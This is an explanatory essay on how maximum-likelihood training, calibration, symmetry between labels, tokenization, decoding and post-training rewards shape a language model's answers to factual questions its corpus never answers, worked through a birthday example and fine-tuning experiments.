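# How maximum-likelihood training shapes a language model's predictions on factual questions it has not seen

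## Maximum likelihood, unseen questions and calibration

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. Developers build large ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numerical parameters to give high probability to a very large body of existing text, the training corpus. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood. The corpus contains answers to many factual questions, which the finished model can often reproduce, but it leaves far more questions unanswered. For example, perhaps no web page gives the birthday of a certain retired bus driver in Leeds. A model asked for that date must still assign probabilities to possible continuations, and it will often produce a date. If the date is wrong, it is usually called a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact.

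A question is unseen if the corpus neither states its answer nor allows anyone to deduce it. A false answer to such a question can have two causes. The model may have spread its probability over many candidate answers, as the evidence warrants, and the software then drew one at random. Or the model may have put nearly all its probability on one answer without good reason. The answer looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking the probabilities.

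### From a prompt to the probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

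To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability, and once "Charles" stands in the text, so should "Darwin". If the model gives "Charles" 0.9 and then gives "Darwin" 0.95, the answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In general,

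P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Any probability distribution over whole texts can take this form, as Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out, so predicting one token at a time is no statistical handicap. It also means that one can speak of the probability of an answer and not only of a token. Where an answer has several wordings ("7 July", "July 7th"), its probability is the sum over them.

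A separate decoding rule picks tokens from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Sampling with a temperature below 1 falls between the two, because it favors probable tokens more strongly. In the textbook's example, dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. You can therefore tell little about the distribution from a single answer. Under greedy decoding, a model outputs its most probable candidate every time, whether that candidate's probability is 2 percent or 98 percent, and it may use the same unhedged wording in both cases.

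### What maximum likelihood minimises

Suppose a corpus holds ten medical notes, each containing the words "The patient's blood group is", with nothing before them to tell the patients apart. Five notes continue with O, three with A and two with B. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole text, which here is the product of the probabilities it gives to the ten recorded blood groups. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners take the logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms and reverse the sign. The result is called the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, and the model with the highest likelihood always has the lowest loss.

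| Probabilities for O, A, B | Likelihood of the ten notes | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.000034 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.000017 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0000033 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00000000009 | 2.31 | 1.28 |

(The logarithms are natural.) The best model has probabilities equal to the frequencies. The model that is nearly certain of O, the most common group, does worst by a wide margin. Its loss is a little lower on the five notes with O, but it is 4.6 on each of the other five.

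This is no accident of the numbers. Let pᵢ be the true frequency of answer i and qᵢ the model's probability for it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The term −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the true frequencies, which does not depend on the model. The remaining term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is the excess in the table's last column. Since log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the sum Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

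*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best average score only by reporting exactly the probabilities she believes. Log loss is strictly proper, even though it is calculated only from the probability given to the answer that occurred, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) remarks. The other answers still affect the score because any probability given to them reduces what is left for the true one.

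The logarithm matters because a score equal to the probability given to the true answer would reward exaggeration. In the blood-group case, the honest forecast would earn 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 on average, while putting all the probability on O would earn 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery single out this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal. Accuracy, which counts only whether the top answer was right, neither rewards nor penalises exaggeration, so a model with 0.5 on O and a model with 0.98 on O both score 50 percent. Of these three scores, only log loss gives the honest forecast a better average score than every other forecast. This also holds for long answers. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that the loss on a whole sequence is equivalent to the losses on its tokens, and that it is lowest only when every next-token distribution matches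 the true one.

### Loss on the corpus and loss on new questions

Nothing in the ten notes distinguished the patients, but real notes carry names. A network with enough parameters can then store each patient's blood group and give it a probability close to 1, which reduces its loss on the corpus almost to zero. Two such networks can have identical loss on the corpus and still make different predictions for new patients. Suppose that, for a new name, one gives the three blood groups probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If blood groups are as common among new patients as among the old, the networks' expected losses on new patients are 1.03 and 2.31.

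So the argument for honest probabilities concerns expected loss on new questions, but training lowers the loss on a sample, which does not by itself determine the answers to unseen questions. *Position* (2024), a paper on what statistical theory leaves unexplained about language models, describes a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Two models can both be perfect on test strings from this language and still give different continuations of a prompt that breaks its rules. Such prompts have probability zero in the language, so even expected loss does not measure how a model continues them.

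The architecture, the optimisation procedure and the regularities the network learns, rather than the training loss, must then determine the model's predictions on unseen questions. There are reasons to expect these to help with calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that present models train on so much data that lowering the loss on the corpus effectively lowers it on new text, whereas older image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly and were overconfident. This argument is persuasive for text in general, but less so for a rare kind of question, which contributes very little to the average loss.

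An even spread of probability over several answers is also harder to learn than a single right answer. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyzes a network's last layer and finds that a context with k equally likely next tokens takes about k times as much capacity to store as a context with one. The gap between likely and unlikely tokens also grows k times more slowly at the start of training. Because each training example shows only one of the k tokens, the learned probabilities keep fluctuating around the even spread. The capacity result assumes that every context has its own random set of likely tokens. Questions about blood groups all share one set, so a network can presumably learn a single spread and reuse it, which would take much less capacity.

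### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow a pattern

Whether a question is unseen depends on whether its answer follows from a rule the model has learned, as well as on whether the answer appears in the corpus. Few corpora contain the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and contrast them with arbitrary facts, such as a report that a certain person had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be derived from a rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) illustrates the same division with grammar, where "jumped" follows from a rule but a learner has to memorise "went", like the name of the capital of France.

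Their paper turns this into a mathematical model in which a fixed rule labels most of the training examples and a coin toss labels the rest. The learner must apply the rule to new examples and recall the coin-toss labels of examples it has seen. It isn't tested on coin-toss labels it hasn't seen, which is reasonable because it has no way to predict them. For those, one can only examine how the learner distributes its probability across the possible labels.

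Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the definition that theorists now use. Each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the correct answers to all other questions. A learner who knew the answers to all the other questions would therefore still have no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

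Real facts are seldom entirely predictable or entirely random. A surname may hint at ancestry and so shift the odds among blood groups without determining the answer. A birthday is also not random to someone who has the birth certificate, so randomness here depends on whether the learner can find a pattern. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) notes that a high loss may mean that the world is random or only that it is too complex for the models under consideration.

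### Calibration

If a model's probabilities are honest, they should agree with how often it is right. This agreement is calibration. The classic illustration is the statistician Philip Dawid's weather forecaster: on the days when she announces a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. For a model that answers questions, take all the answers to which it gave probability v. The model is perfectly calibrated if a fraction v of them is right, for every value of v that it uses. An invented model with 3,000 answers might look like this:

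| Probability given to the answer | Answers | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The model is calibrated at 70 percent and at 1 percent, but overconfident at 90 percent. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers at each probability. Here it is 10 percentage points.

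A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. This would happen if it gave only answers like the thousand at 1 percent, of which 990 are false. A date drawn uniformly from the calendar is an answer of this kind. The 400 false answers at 90 percent are a different failure, because the stated probability is also wrong.

Calibration also does not require any knowledge of the particular case. Gopalan and Hu observe that a predictor which always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, weather forecasters can base a forecast for 4 July on the record of past Julys. This uses the marginal distribution, which is how often each outcome occurs regardless of the day's circumstances. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that they spread probability too widely to be of much use. But between two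 calibrated models, the one that correctly concentrates its probability has the lower expected log loss.

A miscalibrated model can lower its expected loss by adjusting its probabilities. If the model in the table replaced every 90 percent with 60 percent, its average loss for predicting whether those answers are right would fall from 0.98 to 0.67. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. They argue that a large network could learn such a simple correction, so thorough training should already have made it. The argument is partly heuristic, and it covers only the average over all questions. Suppose that 900 of the answers at 70 percent concern familiar people, with 680 right, and 100 concern unfamiliar people, with 20 right. The table would still show 700 of 1,000 answers right at 70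 percent, which hides the model's overconfidence about unfamiliar people.

### Base models and post-training

Everything so far applies to pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large corpus by maximum likelihood. Developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training. They usually train it first on examples of instructions and good responses, still using cross-entropy loss, and then use reinforcement learning or a related method to raise the probability of responses that earn a high reward. A reward for being right or for pleasing a judge is not a log loss, so the derivation above gives no reason to expect calibrated probabilities from training on it.

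Post-training tends to make a model's calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. This result covers only one model, now old, choosing among four lettered options. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding to open-ended questions. It reports that base models were remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically damaged this calibration. Post-training can also teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of answering, which prevents false statements without adding knowledge. A wrong date from an assistant is therefore poor evidence about the effects of maximum-likelihood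 training, unless one also knows how the model was trained afterward.

In theory, a base model should match the answer frequencies among questions that look alike. The theory leaves open whether a trained network does this when the corpus doesn't contain the answer, by spreading its probability over the answers it cannot tell apart, and under what conditions it settles on one of them instead.

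## A worked case: a birthday the corpus never mentions

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai. They requested the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

If the corpus contains neither the birthday nor any hint of it, the model has no information that favours any of the 365 possible dates (ignoring 29 February). The best probabilities are then easy to calculate, but it is harder to say whether maximum-likelihood training leads a network to them.

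### What a favorite date costs

If every date is equally likely to be the true one, a model with probabilities q₁, …, q₃₆₅ has an expected loss of −(1/365) Σ ln qᵢ. With 1/365 on each date, this comes to ln 365, or about 5.90 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Now suppose that another model puts half its probability on 3 July and spreads the other half evenly, so that each remaining date gets 1/728. Its loss is ln 2 = 0.69 if Kalai was born on 3 July and ln 728 = 6.59 if he was not. The expected loss is

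(1/365) × 0.69 + (364/365) × 6.59 = 6.57.

Compared with spreading probability evenly over all 365 days, favoring one day lowers the loss by 5.21 nats in one case out of 365 and raises it by 0.69 nats in the other 364.

| Probability on the favorite date | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the even spread | Chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/365 (no favorite) | 5.90 | 0 | 1/365 |
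| 0.10 | 5.99 | 0.09 | 1/365 |
| 0.50 | 6.57 | 0.67 | 1/365 |
| 0.99 | 10.47 | 4.57 | 1/365 |

The chance of a right answer is 1/365 in every row, whichever decoding rule the software uses. The top date has that chance whatever date it is. A sampled date is right with probability Σ qᵢ/365, which is also 1/365 because the qᵢ add up to 1. As with the blood groups, log loss can therefore distinguish the models even though their accuracy is the same.

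The penalty for favoring one date grows slowly at first. If a model gives one date a probability of 10 percent, more than 36 times its share under a uniform prediction, its expected loss rises by only 0.09 nats. So even where log loss does apply to new people, it discourages mildly favoring a date much less than being nearly certain of it.

### Why the corpus leaves the answer open

A model could consist only of a table of probabilities, with a row for each person and a column for each date. The probabilities in a row must add up to 1 but are otherwise free. The likelihood is the product of the true-date entries for everyone whose birthday the corpus gives, so it is highest when each of those entries is 1. Kalai's row does not appear in the product, so any probabilities in that row give a maximum-likelihood solution.

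Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss does not depend on Kalai's row, so the gradient for that row is zero and the row keeps its initial values.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes next-token training as fitting a list of distinct contexts, each with the frequencies of the few tokens that followed it in the corpus. In real training, too, a prompt outside the list adds no term to the loss. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt instead of a separate row for each, so its prediction for Kalai depends on weights fitted to other people's birthdays.

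### What shared parameters learn from other people

The simplest shared parameter is a bias, a number that the model adds to a date's logit whoever the question is about. Take a softmax model that has nothing else. Its probability for date j is pⱼ = exp(bⱼ) / Σ exp(bₖ), the same for everyone. If the corpus gives N birthdays, nⱼ of them on date j, the log-likelihood is Σ nⱼ ln pⱼ. Its derivative with respect to bⱼ is nⱼ − N pⱼ, and setting this to zero gives

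pⱼ = nⱼ / N.

The model reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data and applies them to people it has never seen. If the corpus gives the birthdays of 3,650 people, ten for each date, but not Kalai's, the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365 of being Kalai's birthday.

If the logits also depend on the person, the derivative becomes nⱼ − Σ pⱼ(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the people in the training data. It is zero at the maximum, so the model's average probability for date j across those people must equal nⱼ/N. Statisticians call this the balance property. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves it for maximum-likelihood fits in generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, provided the model uses the standard ("canonical") link between its score and its prediction. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the balance also holds within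 each category that has its own 0-or-1 feature in the model. So if the last layer of a network had a feature that was 1 for birthday questions and 0 for all other text, the fitted model's average prediction on the birthday questions in its training data would match the marginal distribution of birthdays there.

The condition constrains only an average over the training examples. The lookup table satisfies it exactly, because it gives date j a probability of 1 for the nⱼ people born on that date and 0 for everyone else, which averages to nⱼ/N. The table's row for Kalai could still contain any distribution over dates.

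The order of learning may have more influence on what the model predicts for the missing birthday. A bias receives a gradient from every example, but a parameter that matters for only one person receives one only from that person's examples. The model should therefore learn overall frequencies before individual facts. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) report in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that after a few hundred updates a typical model outputs the overall token frequencies of its corpus. When they set the final biases to the logarithms of those frequencies before training, translation models learned more efficiently and performed better in the end. Whether a model still relies on such averages for unfamiliar questions at the end of training has to be tested, but some networks do revert to them.

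Not every language model has a bias of this kind. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) points out that GPT-2 has none in its last layer. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found something with the same effect in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families. Before the softmax, a network multiplies its last internal state, a long vector, by a matrix to get the logits. One direction for that vector produces logits close to the logarithms of the corpus's token frequencies, so adding more of it works like a bias toward common tokens. Pythia's published training checkpoints show that the direction was missing at the start and appeared within a few thousand steps. The frequencies come from text of every sort, where commas and full stops rank at the top, so they carry little information about birthdays. Liu and colleagues speculate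 that models also have similar directions for particular kinds of token, such as numerals.

A Bayesian forecaster can fill Kalai's row without a network. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution over what the table might contain before she sees any data. If her prior treats the rows as independent and all dates alike, her prediction for Kalai is 1/365 for each date, whatever she learns about other people. She might instead believe that all birthdays come from one unknown set of frequencies, and regard every possible set as equally likely. Her prediction for date j is then

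(nⱼ + 1) / (N + 365).

Suppose the corpus gives 730 birthdays. By chance, about 49 dates will have none. The bias-only model gives those dates a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if a new person was born on one of them. The Bayesian prediction is 1/1,095 for each of those dates and 3/1,095, or 1/365, for a date with two birthdays. The two predictions converge with more data.

Her even row comes from her prior, however, and a prior that leaned toward 1 January would give a different one. The row is also an average over many tables, whereas training produces only one network. Some of those tables may put all their probability on 3 July as Kalai's birthday, balanced by others that do the same for each other date.

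### The symmetry argument

Ordinary training has no explicit prior, but its random starting weights have a similar effect. Two assumptions are enough to show this. The first is that swapping 3 July and 9 October throughout any possible corpus would give an equally likely corpus. The second is that the learner treats labels alike, so swapping the two dates in the training data only swaps the trained network's outputs for them. Because training is random, the second assumption only has to hold for the distribution of possible networks.

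Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the probabilities that the trained network gives to 3 July and 9 October as Kalai's birthday. If we swap the two dates in the data, the average of Q₂ after the swap equals the average of Q₁ before it, because the learner treats labels alike. The swapped corpora are as likely as the original ones, so the swap does not change the average of Q₂. The averages of Q₁ and Q₂ are therefore equal. If any two dates can be swapped this way, all 365 averages are equal.

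Gradient training treats labels alike under fairly mild conditions. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, call this property label-permutation equivariance. They note that gradient descent with momentum, Adam and AdaGrad all have it, as long as the initial weights of the last layer are drawn independently from one distribution. They adapt a result about transformed inputs that Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) obtained in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* by comparing two training runs step by step.

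Suppose that in a second run we swap 3 July and 9 October in the data and also swap the starting weights of the two corresponding outputs. The gradient for the weights of date j is the average of (pⱼ − yⱼ)φ over the training examples, where φ is the network's last internal state and yⱼ is 1 if j is the right answer and 0 if not. The two dates' gradients are therefore swapped as well. After one step the two runs still differ only by the swap, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. This also holds for Adam, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own past gradients, because those gradients are swapped too. Since the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the second run's starting point was exactly as likely as the first's. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) states both requirements for permutations of the inputs, namely that the permutation must preserve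 the update rule and the distribution of starting weights.

This property limits what a learner can do with answers it has never seen. Huang and Li consider addition on a clock face with p hours. If K of the p possible sums never occur as labels in the training data, a learner that treats labels alike gets at least (K − 1)/p of the questions wrong on average. With 10 sums missing out of 100, that is 9 percent. Anyone who knows the rule makes no errors, but the learner has nothing to connect an unused output with the number it stands for. The obstacle is the training rather than a lack of capacity. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that gradient descent leaves a simple feed-forward network unable to distinguish symbols absent from its training data, although the same network could handle them with other weights.

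Dates in real text satisfy the first assumption only roughly. A language model reads dates as well as producing them, so swapping two dates means swapping them throughout the corpus. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) allow only relabelings that preserve fixed relations between tokens, such as memorized associations. By that standard, 25 December cannot be swapped with 9 October, because the text around 25 December mentions Christmas.

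### One network may still have a favorite

Even where the symmetry is exact, the dates' probabilities are equal only when averaged over corpora and random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose a learner picks a date at random for each unseen person and gives it a probability of one half. It treats all labels alike, and its average probability for each date is 1/365. Yet every network it produces has an expected loss of 6.57 nats on new people. Averaging the probabilities of many such networks would lower the loss to 5.90 nats, because the networks assign the high probability to different dates.

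*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that the structure of a deep network can make it assign every input to the same class before training, without any explicit bias. Depth, activation function and data preprocessing all affect this. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) explains the mechanism for two classes with identical data. The random starting weights give each output its own average across inputs. If these averages differ much less than the outputs vary from one input to the next, the network assigns about half the inputs to each class. Otherwise, it assigns most of them to one class. Another seed may favor the other class, so neither is favored on average across seeds. These results measure only which class gets the higher probability, which could be just 50.1 percent for every input, so they show that untrained networks often favor one class,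 but not that they give it a high probability.

Training can shrink such differences. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, study answers that never occur in the training data, under weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights toward zero. They prove that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between the last-layer weights of two such answers by at most

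1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, r the greatest possible length of the last internal state and p the highest probability that either answer receives on any training example. Once the network fits its data well, p is tiny and the distance shrinks. If ηλ is 0.0001 and p is negligible, 50,000 steps reduce it to less than 1 percent of its starting value. The two answers then have nearly the same logit after any prompt, so a single run gives the equality that the symmetry argument promises only on average.

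Lazić and colleagues withheld 100 tokens from small transformers and found that the weights for those tokens became far more alike than the weights for the rest. The same is true of the 99 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. The weights for dates are less likely to become alike, because every date appears many times in a large corpus, and training keeps pushing the weights for different dates apart to fit the people whose birthdays the corpus includes.

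Training can also turn small initial differences into large ones. Musat and colleagues trained simplified transformers on tasks that several different internal mechanisms could solve. The starting weights determined which mechanism a model learned, with sharp boundaries between those that led to different mechanisms. Their tasks did not involve unseen facts, but the result shows why we can infer little about any one network from symmetry across seeds.

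### What breaks the tie

Some departures from an even spread are justified. Births vary somewhat with the season, but if half the dates were 10 percent more common than average and half were 10 percent less common, a model that matched these frequencies would lower its expected loss by only 0.005 nats. A name can be a much stronger clue. Noël is the French word for Christmas, and if one in five people with that name were born on 25 December, with the rest spread evenly, the best expected loss for them would fall from 5.90 to 5.22 nats. For these people, a model trained by maximum likelihood ought to give 25 December a higher probability than any other date.

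Other cues carry no information about the person. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with synthetic comparisons, and at each stage of training they measured which features best predicted the models' choices. Early on, the models chose the country mentioned more often in the corpus. Next they chose by position, either the country the question named first or the one it named last. The models learned to compare areas only if the synthetic examples made up enough of the data. When these made up 0.01 percent or less, the models never stopped relying on position.

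How often a country is mentioned is a reasonable cue to its area, since larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms is 0.62), but the order of two names in a question is unrelated to which country is larger. Chan and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared for every task and size. A model with no information about Kalai might likewise favor dates that are common in text, or choose the second date if the question offered two. Many databases use 1 January as a placeholder for an unknown date, which could be why it was among DeepSeek's answers, though one sample is weak evidence.

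### An even spread, token by token

Tokenization can also break the tie, because a model never assigns probabilities to whole dates directly. Suppose answers have the form DD-MM, as in Kalai's prompt, and the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as some do. To spread probability evenly over dates, the model must then spread it unevenly over the first digit.

| First digit | Dates that begin with it | Probability under the even spread |
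| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 108 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 120 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.049 |

For 3 July, written 03-07, the model must give the four digits probabilities of 108/365, 1/9, 3/4 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/365. The third is high because nine of the twelve months begin with 0. A token can therefore have a fairly high probability even when the whole answer is a pure guess. The four losses are 1.22, 2.20, 0.29 and 2.20 nats, which add up to 5.90.

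If a network gave each of the four first digits a probability of 0.25 and were otherwise perfectly even, each date on the 30th or 31st of a month would get 1/72, about five times its fair share. The expected loss would rise to 6.05. Symmetry between tokens is therefore different from symmetry between answers, and the proofs about gradient training concern the individual outputs of the last layer, which in a language model are tokens.

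### Greedy and sampled answers

Greedy decoding would hide the even spread, because it always takes the most probable next digit. The first digit is 1. The ten digits that can follow are tied, so an arbitrarily small difference in their logits determines which one is chosen. The month then begins with 0, and another tie follows. The software therefore outputs the same date every time, somewhere from the 10th to the 19th of a month between January and September, although that date's probability is only 0.3 percent.

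Greedy decoding can miss the most probable date. Suppose the model gives 3 July three times the probability of any other date. The first digit is then 0 with probability 0.300 and 1 with probability 0.327, so the software picks 1 and can no longer produce 3 July.

Liu and colleagues describe a real case in which greedy decoding hid a good alternative. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, a school math problem about sharing cookies at a party. After "There are 4 friends", the token "invited" had a probability of 16 percent and would have led to a count that included the host, but a comma and the word "and" ranked higher. Greedy decoding chose the comma, and the model then divided the cookies among the four friends alone and got the wrong answer. When the researchers reduced the component that favors common tokens to 65 percent of its strength, "invited" ranked first and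 the model answered correctly.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 shows how the model spreads its probability, but only with more than a few draws. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, three draws will all be different 99 percent of the time. That falls to about 50 percent if it puts half its probability on one date, and to about 0.1 percent if it puts 98 percent there. DeepSeek's three different dates are therefore strong evidence against near-certainty, but they favor an even spread over a single date with half the probability by only two to one. Twenty draws would nearly always distinguish those two cases. A date with half the probability would appear about ten times, while with an even spread, some date would appear three or more times in less than 1 percent of such trials.

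## Models that fall back on the average answer when a question is unfamiliar

The symmetry argument concerns averages over many training runs, so we cannot use it to predict what one trained network does with a question it cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight base model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small set of questions and answers. As questions became less familiar, its predictions approached a single distribution, which the researchers could change by changing the fine-tuning answers.

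### The blind guess

If the base model has often read about the subject of a question, fine-tuning only has to bring out an association that the network already contains. An unfamiliar question offers no such association, so the network would have to memorize the answer from scratch. Kang and colleagues reasoned that the model can still reduce its loss on these examples by giving all of them the same well-chosen prediction. They call this prediction a "blind guess" and define it as the distribution P that minimizes

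Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training answer to example i and L is the loss. P has no access to the question. With log loss, which fine-tuning on example answers also minimizes, the solution is the bias-only model from the birthday example, fitted to the unfamiliar examples alone. The hypothesis is that a model learns this prediction during fine-tuning and then applies it to any new question that is equally unfamiliar.

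To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers gave the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, they computed the log loss on the correct letter. They counted a training question as unfamiliar if the loss was above 0.36, which means that the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short free-form answers, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

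A high score shows only that the base model does not reliably produce the answer, which does not prove that the question is unseen. The corpus may well contain the answer to a trivia question that the model gets wrong ten times out of twelve, and an MMLU problem may be hard because it takes several steps of arithmetic.

### Even over four letters, or split between two

For MMLU, Kang and colleagues built two training sets, each with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In both sets, the answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one set, while in the other, half were B and half were C.

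Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on answers spread evenly across the letters approached 25 percent for each letter, while the other model's approached 50 percent each for B and C. The shift toward B and C appeared even when the correct answer was A or D.

In the B-and-C experiment, the model moved toward the average of the unfamiliar training examples rather than the average of the whole training set, in which B and C each made up 37.5 percent of the answers and A and D 12.5 percent each. The model must therefore have picked up some internal sign of unfamiliarity, although no label in the training data marked which questions were unfamiliar.

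The default prediction is therefore a marginal distribution, which is even only if the training answers were even. An uneven default can be poorly calibrated on new unfamiliar questions. Suppose the correct answers to these questions are spread evenly over the four letters. A model that gives B and C 50 percent each will be right only 25 percent of the time when it answers B. If it instead gives B and C 45 percent each and A and D 5 percent each, its expected loss is 1.90 nats, compared with 1.39 for an even spread. The model is overconfident even though it learned what log loss rewarded in training, because the new questions have different answer frequencies from those it trained on.

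### "I don't know" as the average answer

On TriviaQA the researchers changed only which questions had "I don't know" as their training answer.

| Training answers | Result on familiar test questions | Result on unfamiliar test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers throughout | Mostly correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| True answers for familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | Mostly correct answers | More and more "I don't know" |
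| "I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, true answers for the rest | Some "I don't know" | No shift toward "I don't know" |

According to the 2025 version of the paper, the random set contained the same share of "I don't know" labels as the set that placed them on unfamiliar questions. To learn when to abstain, a model therefore needs to see these labels on questions it cannot answer, not just see many of them. "I don't know" then becomes the most common answer among unfamiliar examples, so the model gives it as its blind guess.

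These trivia results test the hypothesis less strictly than the MMLU results, because the researchers sorted the outputs only into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They did not check whether the wrong answers appeared with the same frequencies as in the unfamiliar training examples. When a question asks for a river, a fine-tuned model presumably still recognizes this and falls back on an average over rivers, rather than ignoring the question entirely and naming an actor. Similarly, for an unknown person's birthday, it would fall back on the distribution of dates among other unfamiliar people.

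### Rewards instead of example answers

Reinforcement learning has a blind guess too, namely whatever behavior earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and added a fifth option to MMLU, E, for abstaining. A random guess among four letters earns on average

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

The fine-tuned models earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models that also lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more, since a guess could not score lower than abstaining. The models that lost nothing for abstaining abstained more. For them, answering was better on average only if the chance p of being right satisfied 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means above 60 percent. The scoring rules of factual benchmarks set similar thresholds.

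Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to choose E half the time, so it already tended to abstain, and the reward could strengthen or weaken that tendency. On TriviaQA, where it initially abstained 40 percent of the time, the incentive to guess can be very small. A guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has an average reward of −2.95, compared with −3 for abstaining, yet the models still shifted toward guessing.

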